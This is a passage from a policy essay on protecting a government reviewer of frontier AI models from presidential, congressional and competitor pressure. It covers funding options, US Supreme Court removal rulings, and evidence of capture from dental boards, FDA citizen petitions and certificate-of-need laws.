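In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its rules. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), published in the Federal Register, gives the commission at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. The commission must cut staff, although the teams that license new reactors may grow, and reduce its committee of outside safety experts to the legal minimum. It must also work on the changes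 with the White House budget office and the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team. The commission said it would comply, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Trump wants wide-ranging NRC overhaul within 18 months* (2025).

The following month Trump dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may dismiss members of such commissions at will, and the dissenting justices named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*).

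The president had good arguments for some of this. Only two of the reactors the commission has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation, although high building costs also discouraged companies from ordering reactors. In 2024 Congress had told the commission not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. An elected government is entitled to want more reactors and to say so in public. The order also applies to every applicant, so it would be hard to use to extort favours from any one of them.

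But it shows how a president can pressure a whole commission at once. The members' staggered terms and separate votes offer little protection against an order that changes their deadlines, staff and income together, especially after one of them has lost his job. In June 2026 the commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended its autonomy and also said that rising demand for power required regulators to license reactors faster (Acharya (2026), in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). He may believe both, but outsiders cannot easily tell, because a chairman who feared for his job might say the same.

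The commission has become faster. On 9 November 2026 it issued a construction permit for four reactors at a chemical site in Texas, on an 18-month schedule. August (2026), in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump*, reports that this was the third advanced reactor project it had cleared for construction that year, and that staff finished the safety review a month early. The commission credited a core team of experts and close work with the applicant. Such close work can be good organisation or the start of capture by the developer, and the permit alone does not show which. The reactors have not been built, so nobody will know for years whether the faster reviews missed anything.

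The company needs a second licence to operate the plant, so the commission will have another chance to find mistakes. A reviewer of AI models could copy this by approving a limited release first and a general one later.

Another change is riskier to copy. According to Newsroom America, a rule from October 2026 lets companies reuse analyses and test data from reactor programmes run by the Energy Department and the military. This avoids repeating good tests, but the commission may also miss a danger that went unnoticed in the original programme.

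### Where the money comes from

The nuclear order also criticizes the commission, which charges applicants by the hour, for "prolonged timelines that maximize fees". The order offers no evidence that staff prolong reviews to collect more fees, but hourly billing does create that incentive, and the cap on total fees that the order requires is a sensible response. A flat fee per application would instead encourage the reviewer to finish quickly and attract more applications. A fee due only on approval would be the worst choice, because the reviewer would lose the fee whenever it stopped a dangerous model.

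The main alternative to fees is an appropriation, in which the legislature sets the reviewer's budget each year. This keeps the reviewer answerable to elected politicians and independent of developers' money, but it also gives those politicians a regular opportunity to punish it. In Denmark, the head of the environment agency resigned because he thought a new government wanted to deprive environmental work of funds.

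Legislators can have strong personal reasons to interfere with regulators. *Politician careers and SEC enforcement against financial misconduct* (Zhao, 2020) found that members of Congress on the committees that oversee the SEC were 31 per cent more likely to lose re-election after the SEC took action against a company in their area. Companies in their districts were less likely to face enforcement and received smaller penalties when they did, and the timing of announcements around elections looked opportunistic. The study does not show that anyone threatened the SEC's budget. But a legislator with a large AI developer in her district would have a similar motive, and a vote on the reviewer's budget would let her act on it. Setting that budget for several years at a time would give her fewer chances to do so.

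Researchers usually count fees as a sign of independence because by independence they mean independence from politicians. Edwards and Waverman included fee income among their 12 safeguards, although the regulators that relied on it were, if anything, slightly less likely to have an adequate budget. Hanretty and Koop also treat fees as more independent than government grants, but they gave the source of funding a weight of only 0.13, so it is almost no guide to how well the rest of the law protects a regulator. They deliberately left out independence from the regulated companies, which is the kind that fees most endanger in an AI reviewer.

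The danger comes from the small number of companies that would pay. Suppose a reviewer costs $80 million a year, roughly what Britain spends on AISI, and five developers pay $16 million each. If one of them stopped building frontier models or moved its launches abroad, the reviewer would lose a fifth of its income and might have to dismiss the staff who had found problems with that developer's models. A telephone regulator with 200 equal payers would lose only 0.5% of its income if one left. If fees depended on the number of models reviewed, a developer that released half of them would pay $40 million. The reviewer's staff would know how much they depended on that developer, so it could influence them without making a threat.

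Voluntary review makes this worse, since a developer that dislikes its treatment can withdraw and stop paying fees. A reviewer that charges no fees can still depend on developers if it runs its tests on computing power they donate. In June 2026, Anthropic promised the US government computing power for this purpose. If a donor changes its mind, the reviewer may be unable to test a model properly.

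A compulsory levy would avoid most of these problems. The law would set each developer's share by a formula, based for example on its AI revenue. The developer would pay the same amount whether it submitted ten models or none, and whatever the reviewer decided. The tax authority would collect the money, so the reviewer would never have to ask a developer for it. If one developer left the market, the others or the treasury would automatically make up the difference. Developers could still lobby the legislature together for a lower levy, but no single developer could reduce the reviewer's income by withholding its models or leaving the market.

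An endowment would protect the reviewer from both politicians and developers by funding it from the returns on a large sum invested once. At a return of 4 per cent, an annual income of $80 million would require an endowment of $2 billion. Testing costs could easily grow faster than the returns, and the reviewer would then have to ask someone for more money. The legislature would also lose a legitimate way to discipline a reviewer that had become lazy or captured. The studies of European regulators compare only government money and fees, so they offer no evidence on how endowed regulators behave.

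A reserve equal to one year's budget would cost $80 million, 4% as much as the endowment. With this reserve and a levy, the reviewer could finish the reviews it had started even if the legislature suspended its income, and a court or the voters would have some time to respond.

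## Find protections that US law still allows

A court can enforce a reviewer's protections only if the Constitution permits them. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down a for-cause removal rule, which lets a president dismiss an official only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct. Such rules have protected American regulators for 90 years. The same day, the Court kept this protection for Federal Reserve governors. An AI reviewer probably wouldn't qualify for the same exception, so a designer has to look for other protections.

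### Why presidents may now dismiss commissioners

The Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) began in March 2025, when President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The law let him dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He alleged none of these and instead told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

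The precedent of *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) supported Slaughter. In that case, the Court ruled that President Franklin Roosevelt had wrongly dismissed a conservative FTC commissioner. It reasoned that the commission did partly legislative and partly judicial work and held no executive power. Congress later relied on that ruling to set up dozens of agencies.

Six of the nine justices overruled it. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the constitution gives the executive power to one president, who cannot carry out the laws alone and can answer for his subordinates only if he can dismiss them. He wrote that voters know whom to blame when one person is in charge. He pointed to the first Congress, which in 1789 accepted that presidents could remove department heads, and to a 1926 ruling about a postmaster. Roberts also doubted that commissions had ever been free of politics,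 because an agency outside the president's control tends to depend more on Congress.

The argument about blame is weaker for model review than for most regulation, because voters can't punish a president for something they don't see, such as a phone call hinting that approval depends on a favour.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the constitution has no clause on removal and that Congress had relied on the old rule for generations. She also warned that other protections depend on that rule. A president can get around a limit on each party's seats by dismissing the other party's members, cut short a long term, or dismiss members until only the chair is left. Most protections a designer might copy from older commissions are therefore weaker than they look.

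Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared some of this concern. He wrote that a business out of favour might survive one agency's investigation, but perhaps not a new rule from a second agency and a prosecution from a third, now that one person can direct all three. He also noted that Congress can hand over a power by a simple majority but may need two-thirds of each chamber to take it back over a president's veto. Congress should therefore write the limits on a blocking power into the law that creates it.

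According to an analysis in Tech Policy Press, by contrast, presidential power would increase only slightly, because presidents already chose commissioners and their chairs. That is a fair point about an agency's general direction, but it is less reassuring about a single case. A loyal chair who wanted to punish a particular company used to need the votes of colleagues whom the president could not easily dismiss for refusing.

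### Why a licensing commission would fall under the ruling

According to Lawfare, a legal-analysis site, senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license AI models well before the ruling, and industry leaders endorsed the idea before Congress in 2023.

The majority did not fully define executive power, but it held that an agency exercises that power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. The majority then examined the FTC's powers one at a time. A commission that licensed models would probably have an equivalent of each.

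| Power the Court called executive | Equivalent in model review |
|---|---|
| Writing rules with the force of law | Setting the level of danger at which a model fails |
| Investigating companies and deciding cases in-house | Testing a model, then approving or refusing it |
| Suing for penalties and other remedies | Suing a developer that releases a model without approval |

Even if Congress left the rules and the lawsuits to other agencies, a commission that only approved or refused models would still be making binding decisions about private companies. Keeping its powers small would not help much either, because the Supreme Court abandoned the idea that some powers are only partly executive. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) treats the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another licensing body, as having already lost its independence.

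A separate tribunal that only heard developers' appeals would have a better chance of keeping for-cause protection for its judges. The majority left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court. But Sotomayor saw no reason why they would be exempt, since the Court also regards judging by executive agencies as executive power. The Regulatory Review's *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* (2026) examines whether such courts can survive presidential control. A designer could give appeal judges for-cause protection, but the regime should be able to work without it.

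Congress could still write such protection for a licensing commission and hope the Court upholds it. This would be risky, because in earlier cases the Court removed the invalid clause and left the rest of the law standing. The president might then control a power to block models that Congress created only because it trusted an independent body to use it. It is safer to assume that the president will control any federal blocking power, and to make the power narrow enough that his control of it would be tolerable.

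### Why copying the Federal Reserve would probably fail

In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. No president had dismissed a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices refused to let him remove her while her lawsuit continued. They held that courts may review a president's reasons and that the cause must be substantial. They also held that Cook had a right to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond, and that Trump's social media post saying "Cook must resign, now!!!" provided neither. The Court did not decide whether he could dismiss her after following proper procedure.

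The Court upheld the Fed's protection mainly because of its history. Roberts traced that history to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and whose directors answered mostly to private shareholders. In his account, the founders had learned from experience to keep monetary policy away from politicians. A new review body could copy the Fed's structure, with 14-year staggered terms, a budget outside Congress's control and privately owned regional branches, but it would lack that history and so might not get the same treatment.

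It is hard to think of a similar body from that period that approved private companies' products without answering to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court might look for such a parallel before it allows another exception. The Court may also be strict about what counts as a parallel. When the dissenters in *Slaughter* offered three early boards as examples, including the one that oversaw the Mint, the majority answered that the president could remove their members.

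Giving the job to the Fed itself would probably not work either. In a footnote, the Supreme Court said it was not suggesting that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy", and testing whether a model can help someone build bioweapons is far from monetary policy. Copying the private ownership of the Fed's regional banks would also risk capture by developers, because they would be the obvious owners.

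Even the Fed's exception has weaknesses. The Court was ruling on an interim application, and four justices dissented. Clarence Thomas argued that the early banks held no governmental power and that the Fed's creators copied a German model rather than those banks. Amy Coney Barrett thought the Fed's constitutional status was outside the scope of the case and saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, objected to settling novel questions on a thin record. But only Thomas argued that the protection was unconstitutional, so the Fed is probably safer than the five-to-four vote suggests.

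### Quorums, supermajorities and Senate confirmation

Congress still decides how an agency works. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists two voting rules Congress could use. A quorum rule requires a minimum number of members before a commission may act. A supermajority rule requires more than a bare majority of votes, which on a commission with a narrow partisan majority usually means winning over someone from the minority party. Both rules can slow an agency or stop it from acting. Requiring a supermajority to block a model also makes dangerous models more likely to get through, as the voting example for a three-member commission showed.

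A president can respond by dismissing the members who disagree. The law should therefore base the number of votes required on the total number of seats, not on the number of members still in office. Otherwise, each dismissal would make the next vote easier to win. Under this rule, dismissing too many members leaves the commission unable to act.

If the commission must vote to block a model, a president who empties it loses the means to threaten developers, but he can also empty it to get a dangerous model released. If it must vote to approve a model, emptying it stops every launch, and developers must then persuade him to nominate new members.

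The Bulwark published a proposal to require that members of both parties be in office and able to take part before an agency acts. This would guarantee that a potential objector is present, though a president could still disable the agency by dismissing that person. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation predicts that agencies will lose their quorums more often after such dismissals, because only Senate-confirmed members can fill the empty seats. Bednar (2026) and a co-author, who studied the voting rules of 76 commissions, argue that a dismissal that destroys a quorum may be unconstitutional if it keeps the government from carrying out the law. They also want courts to hear cases sooner when an agency cannot act, but a developer could not count on winning the constitutional argument before its launch date.

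Senate confirmation can keep out an obviously unsuitable nominee. It also makes dismissals less attractive, because the president needs the Senate's consent for a permanent replacement. Nielson and Walker, in *Congress's Anti-Removal Power*, see this as a way for Congress to discourage dismissals that it cannot forbid. The deterrent works better for a commission than for a single director, because a president can often fill a director's post with an acting official for months. Confirmation also gives senators leverage over nominees. A senator with a large developer in her state could hold up a nominee until he promised to treat the company leniently.

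Congress could also require the president to explain a dismissal in advance, as it has done for inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them without the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later found that he broke the law but did not reinstate them, so a rule like this may do little more than embarrass a president.

### Procedures that bind whoever is in charge

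Congress can also limit what an official may do, whoever holds the job. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. The main example is the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules and decide cases, and lets people challenge the results in court.

For model review, such a law could require a published standard, written reasons for any refusal and a public record of contacts with politicians and companies. The president could still replace an honest reviewer with a loyal one, but the replacement would have to explain in writing why a model that met the standard could not be released. The president would therefore gain less from the dismissal. These requirements seem the most reliable federal protection because they do not depend on anyone keeping their job.

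The White House could still influence the standard. Gorsuch points out that a White House office reviews important rules before agencies issue them, and that Trump extended this review to many independent agencies in 2025. A president could also avoid the procedures by using a power they don't cover, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. Congress exempted decisions under those controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the parts on judicial review. Unless Congress narrows that exemption for AI models, an official who wants a favour may get around the reviewer's careful procedures by going to the Commerce Department.

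### A body that only tests and publishes

In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court said Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work. The Court drew on an earlier ruling that separated the power to enforce laws from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". The majority mentioned the Boy Scouts, Georgetown University and a society of florists, which all have congressional charters, to show that Congress can create a body without giving it executive power.

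A laboratory that tested models and reported to Congress might fit this description. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, works in a similar way. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the president alone cannot dismiss him. But in 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that he may not carry out laws, because Congress can remove him. A laboratory on this model could therefore warn the public about a dangerous model but could not stop its release.

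The review body might not even be able to demand access to models. According to the National Law Review, the Court left little room for such bodies. A power to make companies hand over their models would look a lot like enforcing a mandate against private parties. Congress could require access by statute and leave enforcement to the Justice Department, but the president would then control enforcement and could excuse a developer he liked.

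If developers were not required to give the laboratory access to their models, a developer could pressure it by threatening to withhold its next model. Members of Congress could threaten the laboratory's budget. The president would have less direct influence, though he could tell intelligence agencies not to share the classified information that some tests need. The laboratory would still be useful against extortion, because officials who delayed a model after the laboratory had published a clean result would have to explain why.

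The government's existing testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, so Congress would have to move it or build a second laboratory. The centre's staff may also have less protection against dismissal than before. Gillian Metzger, a law professor, told the ABA Journal that the language of *Slaughter* was broad enough to threaten civil servants, although other precedents still protect them. A 2026 rule also allows tens of thousands more federal jobs to be exempted from the usual protections against dismissal. How the courts interpret the ruling and the rule could affect whether evaluators can report unwelcome results without losing their jobs.

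### Private evaluators under a public agency

Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* called the ruling an opportunity because no federal agency was ever truly independent. One alternative is for a government agency to certify private organisations to do the testing, since presidents cannot dismiss those organisations' employees.

The law limits how much the agency can leave to private organisations. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund, and a private company estimates how much money the fund will need each quarter. Opponents argued that the FCC had given this private company a government power. The Court disagreed because the FCC stayed in control. The FCC made the policy, could revise the company's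 estimates and heard appeals against the company's decisions.

By the same reasoning, a private evaluator could probably run the tests and recommend a result, as long as a public agency set the standard and made the final decision. A law that made the evaluator's verdict final would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge. But the agency's head would answer to the president, so the White House could use the supervision that makes private testing lawful to influence reviews. An official could threaten to withdraw an evaluator's certificate or overrule its report.

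Developers would have even more influence if they chose and paid their own evaluators, because evaluators known to be strict would lose customers. The agency could prevent this by assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund. It could also publish each evaluator's report before making its decision, so that anyone could see when an official had rejected the evidence.

### State and foreign reviewers

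The rule in *Slaughter* concerns the federal executive, so it does not stop a state from giving its own officials for-cause protection. A state with a large market could require review of models sold there. Governors and legislators could then apply pressure, and a developer could threaten to move its offices or withdraw its product. If several states required approval, each could demand something in return. States would also lack the classified information that federal testers have.

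The federal government could pressure a state reviewer by trying to override the state law that authorizes it. According to Lawfare, the FTC has recently asserted that federal law implicitly displaces state AI laws. Courts may reject that claim, but the president now controls the FTC, and a long lawsuit would leave developers unsure which rules to follow. Congress could settle the question by passing a law that either allows or forbids state review of models.

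An American agency could also accept test results from a foreign body such as Britain's AISI. This would save time and give the agency a second opinion that American officials could not easily rewrite. The agency would have to treat the results as evidence and make the decision itself. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as binding American law, partly because of doubts about giving lawmaking power to an international body.

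American officials could still weaken this check by denying foreign testers access to models. The June directive against Anthropic required a licence for foreign users, which, read literally, included British government testers.

Foreign reviewers also answer to their own governments. AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the country's AI industry, so a minister could ask it to go easy on a company planning a large investment. The EU's AI Office belongs to the European Commission. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, which gives the office some protection from national politicians, but the Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements. After the Commission fined Google in September 2025, Trump threatened a trade investigation that could have led to tariffs. He could make a similar threat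 over a refused AI model, and the Commission would have to weigh the danger of the model against the cost to European exporters.

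## Keep competitors out of the decision

Rival developers understand frontier models better than almost anyone else, but each gains when another's launch is late. A reviewer needs their evidence but should not let them vote, choose the tests or decide when to stop a launch. American governments have given competitors similar powers over dentistry, medicines and hospitals, so there is evidence of how competitors use them.

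### Why a company might want strict rules

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek regulation and that it mostly works for their benefit. This is called capture theory. Companies often prefer a limit on new competitors to a subsidy, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it. A few companies gain a lot from such a limit, so they fight for it, while each customer loses too little to notice. Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be higher where many farmers owned trucks and lower where trucks competed most directly with railways.

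Capture theory doesn't explain every regulatory decision. Around 1980 the United States removed many controls on airlines and trucking, although most of the companies protected by these controls wanted to keep them.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can gain from a rule that costs it money, as long as the rule hurts its rivals more. Suppose a new safety test costs every developer $30 million. Birch, the rival developer in the earlier example, sells $10 billion of AI services a year and hardly notices. A newcomer with sales of $150 million loses a fifth of its revenue and leaves the market. If Birch then earns an extra $50 million from the newcomer's customers, it ends up $20 million better off because of the test.

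The test may still be worth having, but the reviewer can learn very little from Birch's support for it. Competitor capture is hard for a safety-minded designer to spot because it can look like high standards.

### What happened when dentists regulated teeth whitening

North Carolina's dental board licenses dentists and acts against people who practise without a licence. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2015), the board had six dentists, one dental hygienist and one consumer. The state's dentists elected the six dentist members.

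In the early 2000s, salons and shopping mall kiosks began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to North Carolina's dental board. According to the Supreme Court, most objected to the low prices and few mentioned harm to customers. The board argued that whitening was legally dentistry, so doing it without a licence was a crime. Horty Springer's *N.C. State Bd. of Dental Exam'rs v. F.T.C. (Summary)* reports that the board sent at least 47 letters telling whiteners and their suppliers to stop.

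The FTC (2011) ruled unanimously that the board had illegally shut out competitors and offered no legitimate justification. It ordered the board to stop telling non-dentists to give up teeth whitening. The board replied that antitrust law did not apply to it because it was an arm of the state.

In 2015 the Supreme Court rejected that defence by six votes to three. A board controlled by people active in the market it regulates keeps its immunity only if the state actively supervises it. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote, in an opinion quoted by Courthouse News, that professional ethics can mix with the wish to limit competition, and that even the professionals may find it hard to tell them apart. A dentist on the board may have sincerely believed that kiosks were dangerous. An engineer from Birch could just as sincerely believe that Alder's model needs another month of tests, so a rule that excludes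 only dishonest people would not be enough.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that the board was plainly a state agency and that states would not know how many practitioners they could put on a board. Under the ruling, a state that put developers' employees in charge of AI review would risk antitrust lawsuits. The ruling covers only state bodies, so Congress would have to write its own rule for a federal reviewer.

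### How common such boards are, and what they cost

Allensworth (*Foxes at the Henhouse*, 2017) checked the laws behind all 1,790 state licensing boards, which regulate almost 30 per cent of American workers. The law required practising licence holders to hold a majority of seats on 85 per cent of the boards. Licence holders probably had even more control in practice, because some boards barred outside members from certain votes and many outsiders' seats were empty.

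The Supreme Court's ruling does not seem to have changed who sits on dental boards. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guardians or Gatekeepers?* reports that people active in the market still hold at least 67 per cent of the seats on every board. This does not prove that states ignored the court, because the foundation campaigns against licensing rules and states could also comply by supervising their boards more closely.

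For her 2025 book *The Licensing Racket*, Allensworth attended hundreds of hours of board meetings and interviewed more than 180 people involved in regulating 28 professions. According to Vanderbilt Law School's summary of her findings, *Why Professional Licensing Doesn’t Work*, boards resisted outsiders. Cosmetology boards, for example, tried to bring African-style hair braiding under their control. But boards were lenient towards their own members, and often protected the careers of practitioners who were plainly dangerous.

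This is the most worrying part of the evidence for AI review, because a panel of people from the large laboratories might be harsh towards a newcomer and lenient towards one another. It could then delay safe models and approve dangerous ones. Adding more developers to balance the panel would help with neither problem if they all wanted fewer competitors and lighter reviews for themselves.

The economic effects of licensing are easier to measure than the behaviour of boards. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) compares occupations that some states license and others do not, such as opticians and electricians. Licensing raised wages by 15 per cent and reduced employment by 29 per cent. It also improved quality somewhat, and customers valued the work enough more to offset 80 per cent of the rise in prices. Overall, licensing reduced the value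 that workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12 per cent.

These results don't justify abolishing licences for dangerous work. When Kleiner and Soltas extended them to occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, licensing appeared to make people better off. They also assumed that bad work harms only the customer. If a model helped someone make a pathogen, most of the victims would never have used the model, which strengthens the case for review. The study also doesn't compare boards run by practitioners with other boards, so we can't tell from it how much of the loss was due to who sat on them.

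### Use competitors' expertise without giving them a vote

Practitioners sit on licensing boards because they understand the work, and Allensworth accepts that self-regulation may bring expertise. The case for including practitioners is stronger in AI, because most people able to evaluate a frontier model have worked for an AI lab or may join one later.

But the jobs within a review need different kinds of knowledge. Designing a test of whether a model gives help with pathogens and interpreting an odd result both take technical skill. Once experts have explained the results, a doctor, a bank supervisor or a former judge could also have the judgement to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Current employees of developers could therefore answer the voting members' questions on the record and then leave the room. They should not vote, choose the tests for a particular model or see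 another developer's confidential files.

Former employees need different rules, and American law offers a starting point. Federal officials commit a crime if they take part in a matter that affects their own finances, or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. Ethics rules also usually keep them out of matters for a year if those matters involve a former employer.

Barring evaluators from reviewing a former employer's model can backfire. Suppose a review body has 20 evaluators, four from each of five developers. If it removes former employees of one developer, Alder, from the review of Alder's model, the remaining 16 all come from Alder's rivals. This reduces the risk that Alder captures the review but increases the risk that its competitors do. A better rule would limit each team to one person from any single developer and reserve at least half the places for people from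 universities, government or security companies. The review body would have to train or recruit those people in advance.

Shares create the same problem, since an evaluator who owns part of Birch gains if Alder fails. Evaluators should therefore have to sell their shares in every frontier developer and in the large companies that invest in them, though they could keep broad index funds. Employees of private laboratories cannot always sell their shares. A blind trust doesn't solve this, because the evaluator still knows what went into it. Anyone who cannot sell should stay out of all reviews of individual models until they can.

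Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied votes on the committees that advise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. She found some evidence that members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote for it, while members who also had ties to its competitors were not. The ties may not have caused the votes, because an expert who already believes in a drug is more likely to work with its maker.

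Rules about future jobs have to start before an evaluator leaves. An evaluator should report any job approach from a developer within a few days, and stop work on that developer's models and its rivals' models while the two are in talks. The evidence on securities regulators supports the paid year that evaluators would spend away from companies they have reviewed after leaving. That year would also cover rivals that benefited from a harsh review.

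Assigning evaluators at random makes it harder for anyone to win over the right one in advance. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things together, it cannot show how much random assignment achieved alone.

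Anthropic proposed something similar in June 2026. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a plan for evaluators with no financial ties to the developer, and for a system of ratings and assignments to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. But if only three teams in the country can test for a particular danger, a developer can win favor with all three. Repeating the measurements may then matter more than assigning evaluators by lottery. A second team could rerun a tenth of the tests, chosen after the first team submits its results.

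### How drug makers used complaints to delay rivals

A rival without a vote can still slow a review by complaining. The best evidence on strategic delay comes from drug approvals. When a drug's patent expires, other manufacturers can sell cheaper copies, called generics, once the FDA approves them. Since the 1970s, anyone has been able to file a citizen petition asking the agency to act, or not to act, on grounds such as safety. Brand-name drug makers used these petitions to argue that a generic needed more tests or that the body would absorb it differently from the original.

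Delaying a competitor could be very profitable. Healthcare Brew's *Citizen petitions can curb generic drug competition, costing billions* (2023) cites an estimate that petitions delayed generic versions of the sleeping pill Ambien for 1,225 days, during which its maker sold $3.1 billion of the drug.

Congress tried to stop this in 2007 with section 505(q) of the main drug law. Its most important provisions are:

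- The FDA may not delay a generic because of a petition unless it decides that a delay is necessary to protect public health.
- The FDA must answer within 180 days, which Congress cut to 150 in 2012.
- Petitioners must certify when they learned of the problem, and that they have included unfavourable information.
- The FDA may dismiss a petition at once if its main purpose is delay and it raises no valid issue on its face.

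*Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (Feldman, Frondorf and colleagues, 2017) examines 249 petitions from 2000 to 2012 that could have delayed a generic. There were two in 2000 and 28 in 2012, so the reform had not ended the practice. Of the 158 petitions with a known FDA approval date for the generic, 21 per cent arrived in the last six months before approval. Reviews took about four years on average, so the share would have been roughly 12 per cent if companies had filed at random times.

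The share of petitions filed within 18 months of approval also rose after the reform, from 41 to 56 per cent. Companies may have been filing later, but the new deadline could also explain the rise. When the FDA answers a petition sooner, the petition delays approval less, so the gap between filing and approval shrinks. Late filing is suspicious, but the timing alone does not prove that a company held a complaint back.

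The timing of individual petitions is more damning. The law professor Michael Carrier recounts in *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* that Mylan, which sold the EpiPen allergy injector, petitioned against a competing injector in January 2015. Mylan had probably known about the competitor's application since 2008 and the design since 2010. Bayer filed a petition one day before the patent on its contraceptive Mirena expired.

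### How many of the petitions were right?

Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti found in *Citizen Petitions* that the FDA denied 92 per cent of section 505(q) petitions between 2011 and 2015. The rate was 98 per cent for petitions filed within six months of the end of a patent or other legal protection. Hardly any of the complaints seem to have had merit.

FDA's own figures show a lower denial rate. Its *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* covers 265 petitions resolved between 2008 and 2023. The agency denied 71 per cent, granted 4 per cent, and partly granted 22 per cent. From 2011 to 2015, it fully denied 69 per cent and partly denied 25 per cent. Carrier and Minniti's figure is close to the sum of those two, so they probably counted partial denials as denials.

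About a quarter of the petitions were right about something. The share that exposed a real danger was probably lower, because the agency might have done some of what they asked anyway. But a reviewer that ignored all complaints from competitors would miss some useful warnings, and for AI a single correct warning could matter more than many false ones.

It is also unclear how long the petitions delay approvals. The FDA reported only ten delayed approvals between 2008 and 2015, and its commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, said that petitions had rarely delayed a specific generic but did burden the staff, according to The Center for Biosimilars' *FDA Takes Steps Against Citizen Petitions*. But the agency did not count a delay if it answered within 150 days. It also often denied a petition and approved the generic on the same day. In those cases, Carrier points out, the petition may have held up the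 approval, or the agency may have held back its denial to avoid a lawsuit, and outsiders cannot tell which. A reviewer of AI models could avoid this doubt by recording when it would have finished without the petition.

For at least a decade, the FDA never used its power to dismiss bad petitions. Staff could not tell a company's motive from its petition, and they did not want to dismiss a safety complaint that might prove correct. In 2019 the FDA published guidance on how it would recognise petitions meant to cause delay, and said it would refer them to the FTC. FDA's *Fifteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* describes one referral, of a petition that the agency answered in 37 days. The FDA received four section 505(q) petitions in the 2023 financial year, and no such petition delayed an approval that year. The agency thinks the guidance may have contributed to the decline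 in petitions, but companies may also have found better ways to delay generics.

Penalties after the event have worked less well. In 2017 the FTC sued ViroPharma, which had sent the FDA 24 petitions and 22 other filings about a single drug. The FTC estimated that this cost buyers hundreds of millions of dollars. The courts dismissed the case without deciding whether the filings were abusive, because the FTC had used a power that covers only current or imminent violations and the company had stopped filing years earlier.

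The reform also had a drawback for safety. To meet the deadline, the FDA has to deal with section 505(q) petitions before other petitions that may raise more serious dangers. A reviewer of AI models would repeat this mistake if it promised to answer rivals within ten days but set no deadline for answering independent researchers.

### When incumbents may argue that nobody needs a newcomer

Most American states require a certificate of need before someone can open or expand certain health services. New York passed the first such law in 1964, and in 1974 Congress pushed other states to follow, hoping that fewer unnecessary hospital beds would lower costs. Congress abandoned the policy in the 1980s, but many states kept their laws. Existing hospitals can typically object to an application and demand a hearing.

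Dipendra Tiwari and a partner wanted to open a home care agency for Nepali speakers in Louisville, Kentucky. A large hospital group opposed the application. The state refused it because its formula showed no need for another agency, without having to find the applicants unsafe or incompetent. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the law, despite doubts about whether it was wise.

Defenders of these laws argue that surgeons who do more operations do them better, so a state should not spread patients across too many hospitals. Studies of heart surgery conflict on this. No similar argument applies to frontier models, because a second good model does not make the first one less safe.

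A reviewer of AI models should never consider whether the market needs another model or how a launch would affect existing developers. It should answer complaints, such as a company's report of a danger in a rival's model, without making the complainant a party to the review. Objectors in certificate-of-need cases can often call witnesses and appeal, which lets them prolong a case even when their evidence is weak.

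### A procedure for a rival's warning
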